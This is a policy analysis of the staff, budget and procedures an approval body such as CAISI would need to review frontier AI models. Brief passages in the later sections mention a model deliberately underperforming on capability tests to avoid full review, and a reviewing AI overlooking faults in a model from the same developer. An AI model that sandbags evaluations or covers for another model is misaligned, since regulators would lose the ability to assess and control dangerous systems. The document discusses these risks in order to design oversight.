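Even if private reviewers did most of the testing, the government would still need people to license them, check their work and sign the approvals. The number of people needed depends mainly on how many models need review and how long each review takes. On plausible assumptions, an approval body that did the testing itself would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. That is several times what the United States now spends on testing frontier models, but very little compared with what developers spend building them.

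### What CAISI and UK AISI have

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, $10 million came from Congress and the rest from a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff as CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, because it counts only the $10 million a year from Congress. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

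IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It worked out the staff, computing and other spending for each task, interviewed people at leading testing organisations and compared the results with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. A "limited" CAISI, able to run basic tests on new models and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" one, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million.

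The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the industry. Another $10.2 million would pay for sharing findings and working with companies and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The rest covers managers, support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads.

IFP assumes each employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which brings the total to about $350,000 per employee. IFP acknowledges that using one figure for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

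Both estimates are for testing, not approval. An approval body would also need lawyers to write decisions that can survive an appeal, staff to manage applications, and investigators to find models on sale without permission. CAISI can put off a test when its staff are busy, but an approval body that put off a review would hold up a release. However, some of the $84 million pays for work that an approval body could leave to others, such as studying how foreign countries use AI.

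IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what an approval body needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Who runs CAISI

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, has been acting director since then.

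In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISSI, as the unit was by then called. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News, which carried the story, says critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the move to bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money.

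Moving the testers closer to the White House could shorten some waits, since the June releases depended on agreement among senior officials. But it could encourage rubber-stamping, because testers who answer to a political office may find it harder to report an unwelcome result. Publishing the results would provide some protection, but CAISI had reportedly halted its publications by June, when a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the issue.

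According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department would have practical advantages, including national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. CAISI's staff would also no longer work in the same department as the officials who promote American AI exports, though the energy secretary would still answer to the president.

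### Funding for 2027

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), a June presentation, gives the new total as $28 million. With the increase, NIST expected CAISI to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, it expected four in 2027 and five in 2029.

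In late June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later but doesn't provide any. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the low figure to a ceiling set by the House committee that controls spending.

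The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the bill's purpose as voluntary collaboration with industry, so the money would not pay for approvals. Some opponents of heavy regulation also want CAISI to have more resources. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity.

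Congress had not passed a full budget for fiscal 2027 by early December. Temporary funding laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's spending, and the one in force was due to expire on 11 December. Cole (2026) proposed extending it to 19 March 2027 in *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*. The federal loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISSI may have started fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than it had the year before.

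Any increase would probably come at the expense of NIST's other laboratories. The House's version of the 2027 budget would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $725.4 million.

### What reviewing one model involves

Reviewers need access to two versions of a model. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, such as break into a company's network, and the version for customers shows whether the safeguards prevent that use. Reviewers also need to see the reasoning the model writes as it works, and the developer has to tell them about any changes to the model during the review.

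Testers need computing power because they run each model many times. IFP explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Testers therefore have to try several setups to find out how capable the model is. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it found a real solution, tried every possibility until one worked, or failed only because the question was faulty.

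NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists several kinds of test that CAISI runs. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI works with other agencies to assess models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. It also tests how well AI agents resist attacks meant to take control of them.

These tests need different specialists. A security expert can have a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. Biologists can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they combine written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and their own judgement. The 34 posts in NIST's request include two senior specialists in cyber offence, but no job title mentions biology or chemistry. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with other agencies, such as the Energy Department. The same budget request would cut NIST's own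 biotechnology programme by 35%, which would make that expertise harder to find within the agency.

IFP says tests can last many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can later move on to other work. That seems optimistic for frontier models. A hacking test that every model fails this year may be too easy next year, and developers may train their models on a test once it is known. An approval body would probably have to keep most of its test builders.

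An approval body would also need a standard for judging test results. The damage and casualty thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill don't provide one, because a test produces a different kind of number, such as the share of simulated networks that a model can enter. Extra reviewers won't end the wait for approval until someone decides what score means the risk is too high.

### A worked budget

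Suppose that five developers each submit six models a year, and that ten people spend six weeks reviewing each model. These numbers are assumptions, since no country has run an approval system for dangerous AI capabilities. The 30 reviews would take 1,800 person-weeks, which would keep about 35 people busy all year.

Waits rise steeply near full capacity. If the body also kept 30% of its staff time free to limit them, it would need just under 50 people. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost about $17 million a year, not counting computing and test development.

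Fifty people could form five teams of ten. If models arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a model would wait an average of about a week and a half for its review to begin, compared with eight weeks if there were only four teams. Across the year's 30 models, the fifth team would save almost 200 weeks of waiting at a cost of $3.5 million, or less than $20,000 for each week saved. OpenAI earned a gross profit of roughly $16 million a day while GPT-5 was its flagship, so developers ought to be glad to pay for the extra team.

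This calculation leaves out holidays and training. If these take up six weeks of each person's year, the average wait with five teams rises to about three weeks.

The number of staff depends heavily on the number of models and the length of each review. In the table, the other assumptions stay the same and the costs cover only reviewers.

| Models a year | 3 weeks each | 6 weeks each | 12 weeks each |
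|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 people, $3 million | 16 people, $6 million | 33 people, $12 million |
| 30 | 25 people, $9 million | 49 people, $17 million | 99 people, $35 million |
| 100 | 82 people, $29 million | 165 people, $58 million | 330 people, $115 million |

An approval body could have to review a hundred models a year if the law counts every altered version as a new product. The legal definition of a new model could therefore affect the body's budget more than any improvement in its efficiency.

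A small approval body needs proportionally more spare capacity than a large one. If it received ten models a year, two ten-person teams would each be free 42% of the time, but the average model would still wait about three weeks for its review to start because both teams would sometimes be busy.

A shorter deadline doesn't necessarily require more staff in total. The June order allows the government up to 30 days, and doing the same 60 weeks of work in that time would take 14 people instead of ten, but they would be free sooner for the next model. Some work can't be sped up by adding people, such as a laboratory task that takes five weeks regardless of how many biologists work on it.

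NIST's plans suggest the estimate of ten people for six weeks may be too low. NIST wanted 34 posts to produce seven more reports a year by 2029, or almost five posts per report. At that rate, 30 reviews would need about 145 people. The 34 posts also cover research and standards, so the number needed for reviews alone should be lower. IFP's $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the industry would pay for about 39 people, which is closer to the worked budget.

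A fuller estimate adds test development and IFP's allowances for other costs.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 49 people at $350,000 | $17 million |
| Test development | IFP's estimate | $25 million |
| Support staff | One for every eight technical staff | $5 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of all staff costs | $5 million |
| Contractors | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $5 million |
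| Computing | 8% of staff costs and overheads | $4 million |
| Total | | $61 million |

That leaves $23 million of IFP's $84 million for lawyers, enforcement and checks after release. The computing figure is the least certain, because tests of AI agents can run for days and reviewers may need to repeat them. If developers supplied the computing, as Anthropic promised in June, it would save public money, but the regulator would depend on the company it was reviewing.

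An $84 million budget spread over 30 models comes to $2.8 million each. That is less than the FDA's fee for a new drug application, which was $3.24 million in fiscal 2023 and has risen since. A $2.8 million charge would have added less than 0.1% to the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development just before GPT-5, but it would add 28% for a company that had spent $10 million training a model. A flat charge would therefore be reasonable only if the approval rule were limited to the largest developers.

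### Paying for reviewers

Fees from developers could prevent delays caused by a lack of money, but they might make the body reluctant to reject applications from the companies that fund it. If only five developers split an $84 million budget equally, each would pay about $17 million, and losing one would cost the body a fifth of its income. The FDA's fees come from a much larger industry.

Some of the FDA's safeguards would suit AI, such as a fee that companies owe whether or not their product is approved, and a legal target for total income. Annual fees based on revenue would be steadier than a charge for each model. If the body charged $2.8 million per model and developers submitted 20 models instead of 30, it would collect $28 million less but still have to pay most of its staff. A charge per model would also encourage developers to describe a new model as a small update.

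Public money could pay the core staff, so that a dispute with one company would not threaten their jobs. IFP also recommends creating a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, for example by paying for fellowships. Voluntary gifts create a bigger conflict of interest than compulsory fees, because a donor that dislikes a decision can stop giving.

### Recruiting and keeping them

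Funding alone won't fill the posts. NIST's request lists salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for technical staff, and leading AI companies can offer several times as much, partly in shares. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders need more than the ordinary federal maximum, and points to special pay authorities that NIST already has. The House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit, but withdrew that one too.

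Higher pay would cost little compared with delay. Doubling IFP's assumed salary for all 49 reviewers would add nearly $10 million a year, or about $320,000 for each of the 30 models, if other running costs stayed the same. It would also help keep experienced reviewers, who are the most likely to notice something wrong. But Congress may object to paying civil servants more than cabinet secretaries earn, and if AI companies still pay much more, some reviewers may avoid offending a future employer.

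Hiring also takes time. NIST assumed that 34 new posts would provide only 25 full-time workers in the first year. At the same rate, a body with 49 posts would have about 37 reviewers in its first year for work that needs 35. Its staff would be busy 94% of the time, and a queue would form at once. Congress could avoid this by funding the posts a year before companies need approval, or by requiring approval only for the most capable models at first.

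Secondments can bring in experts faster. The US government can borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and national laboratories under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which does not cover commercial companies. Agencies can also lend each other employees. IFP considers these arrangements useful stopgaps but says they would not be enough even for a limited CAISI.

People with recent experience of frontier models have often worked for a developer. Transformer notes that Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. It also attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. As with private verifiers, rules about shares and former employers would exclude fewer of these people than a ban would. Developers' engineers could help set up tests of their own models, as OpenAI's did in June, as long as government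 staff chose the tests and judged the results.

Borrowed staff also leave. If a specialist in biological risk goes back to a university after a year, the next biology review may have to wait for a replacement. Hiring some reviewers permanently and others for shorter terms would limit such delays while keeping the body in touch with new research.

### Sorting models by risk

Sorting models into tiers could save more reviewer time than any of these hiring measures would add. Suppose ten of the 30 models get the full review, and four people spend two weeks on each of the other 20. The total workload falls from 1,800 person-weeks to 760, and the body needs 21 people instead of 49.

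A model with new abilities could go into the light tier and be approved with too little scrutiny. To avoid relying on developers' descriptions, the body could run its automated tests on every model and fully review any that did clearly better than approved models. This would work best for abilities that rise together, such as programming and hacking. It might miss a model that had improved only in biology, or one that deliberately did badly on the tests.

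To find out how often this happens, the body could pick two of the 20 light-tier models at random each year and give them a full review. That would require three or four more people. If a full review found a serious problem that the light one had missed, the body would know it had to change its sorting rules.

### Starting the review early

A regulator can also start work before a developer has finished a model. They can agree on the tests, set up secure access and find out which specialists the review will need. Reviewers might test an early version, then repeat only some of the tests on the final one. If this saved two weeks per model, the body could do the same 30 reviews with about 33 people.

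Early work also takes staff time, as the FDA found with its advice meetings. If 30 AI models each needed one comprehensive meeting, and each meeting took about 335 hours of work (the middle of the FDA's range), the meetings would occupy five or six people all year. Unless the body budgeted for them, the queue would get longer.

Working with developers early can also weaken the review. A reviewer who has spent months advising a developer may find it awkward to refuse approval. Having someone outside the advisory team make the final decision would help. Further training can change a model after the early tests, so the body should always repeat the tests for the most serious dangers on the version the developer plans to release.

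### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release reduces the harm from waiting without speeding up the review. A developer could sell a model to a limited group while reviewers finished their work, then offer it to everyone. The developer would earn some income in the meantime, and the wait would be less likely to amount to a ban. If the model had strong hacking skills, security companies could also use it to repair their systems before criminals got access to a similar one.

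A small release gives only limited evidence of safety. If one user in 10,000 would try to misuse a model in a particular way, a group of 100 ordinary users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Carefully chosen partners are even less likely to misuse it. Reviewers should therefore not treat a month without misuse by trusted partners as proof that the safeguards will work after a public release.

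Staged release can also turn into permanent delay if officials feel less pressure to finish the review once important customers have the model. A deadline for the body to allow wider release or explain its refusal would help. So would published rules for choosing the first customers, because officials who control early access can reward their friends. Like other kinds of provisional release, staged release doesn't suit models with downloadable weights.

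### Using AI to review AI

AI could do much of the routine work, including running tests, reading transcripts and drafting reports. If reading the results takes up half of a six-week review, and AI can do four-fifths of the reading, the review would take 3.6 weeks and the body would need about 30 people instead of 49. Laboratory tasks and decisions about acceptable risk would take as long as before.

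The FDA's experience shows the appeal of using AI in reviews and one of the risks. In May 2025 the agency quoted one of its drug officials as saying that an AI pilot had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. The following month it gave all its staff a chatbot called Elsa, which summarises documents and helps with writing. In July CNN reported that employees found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries, but that it had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The FDA's leaders said using Elsa was voluntary.

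AI models have improved a great deal since then and presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a reviewer still has to check their work, which reduces the time saved. An overloaded reviewer may skip the check, and AI would then make rubber-stamping faster and produce a convincing report to support it.

Unlike the FDA, an AI regulator would get its best reviewing tools from the companies it regulates. A model used for review might overlook faults in another model from the same developer, particularly if the two were trained in similar ways. Using tools from several developers would reduce the risk, but those tools could still miss some of the same faults.

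The body could test the AI tools by planting known faults in a sample of transcripts. If a tool found 95 of 100 planted faults and human reviewers found 80, the body would have good reason to let the tool do the first reading. The planted faults would need to include new kinds of misbehaviour, since a tool that recognises familiar kinds may still miss the ability that makes a new model dangerous.
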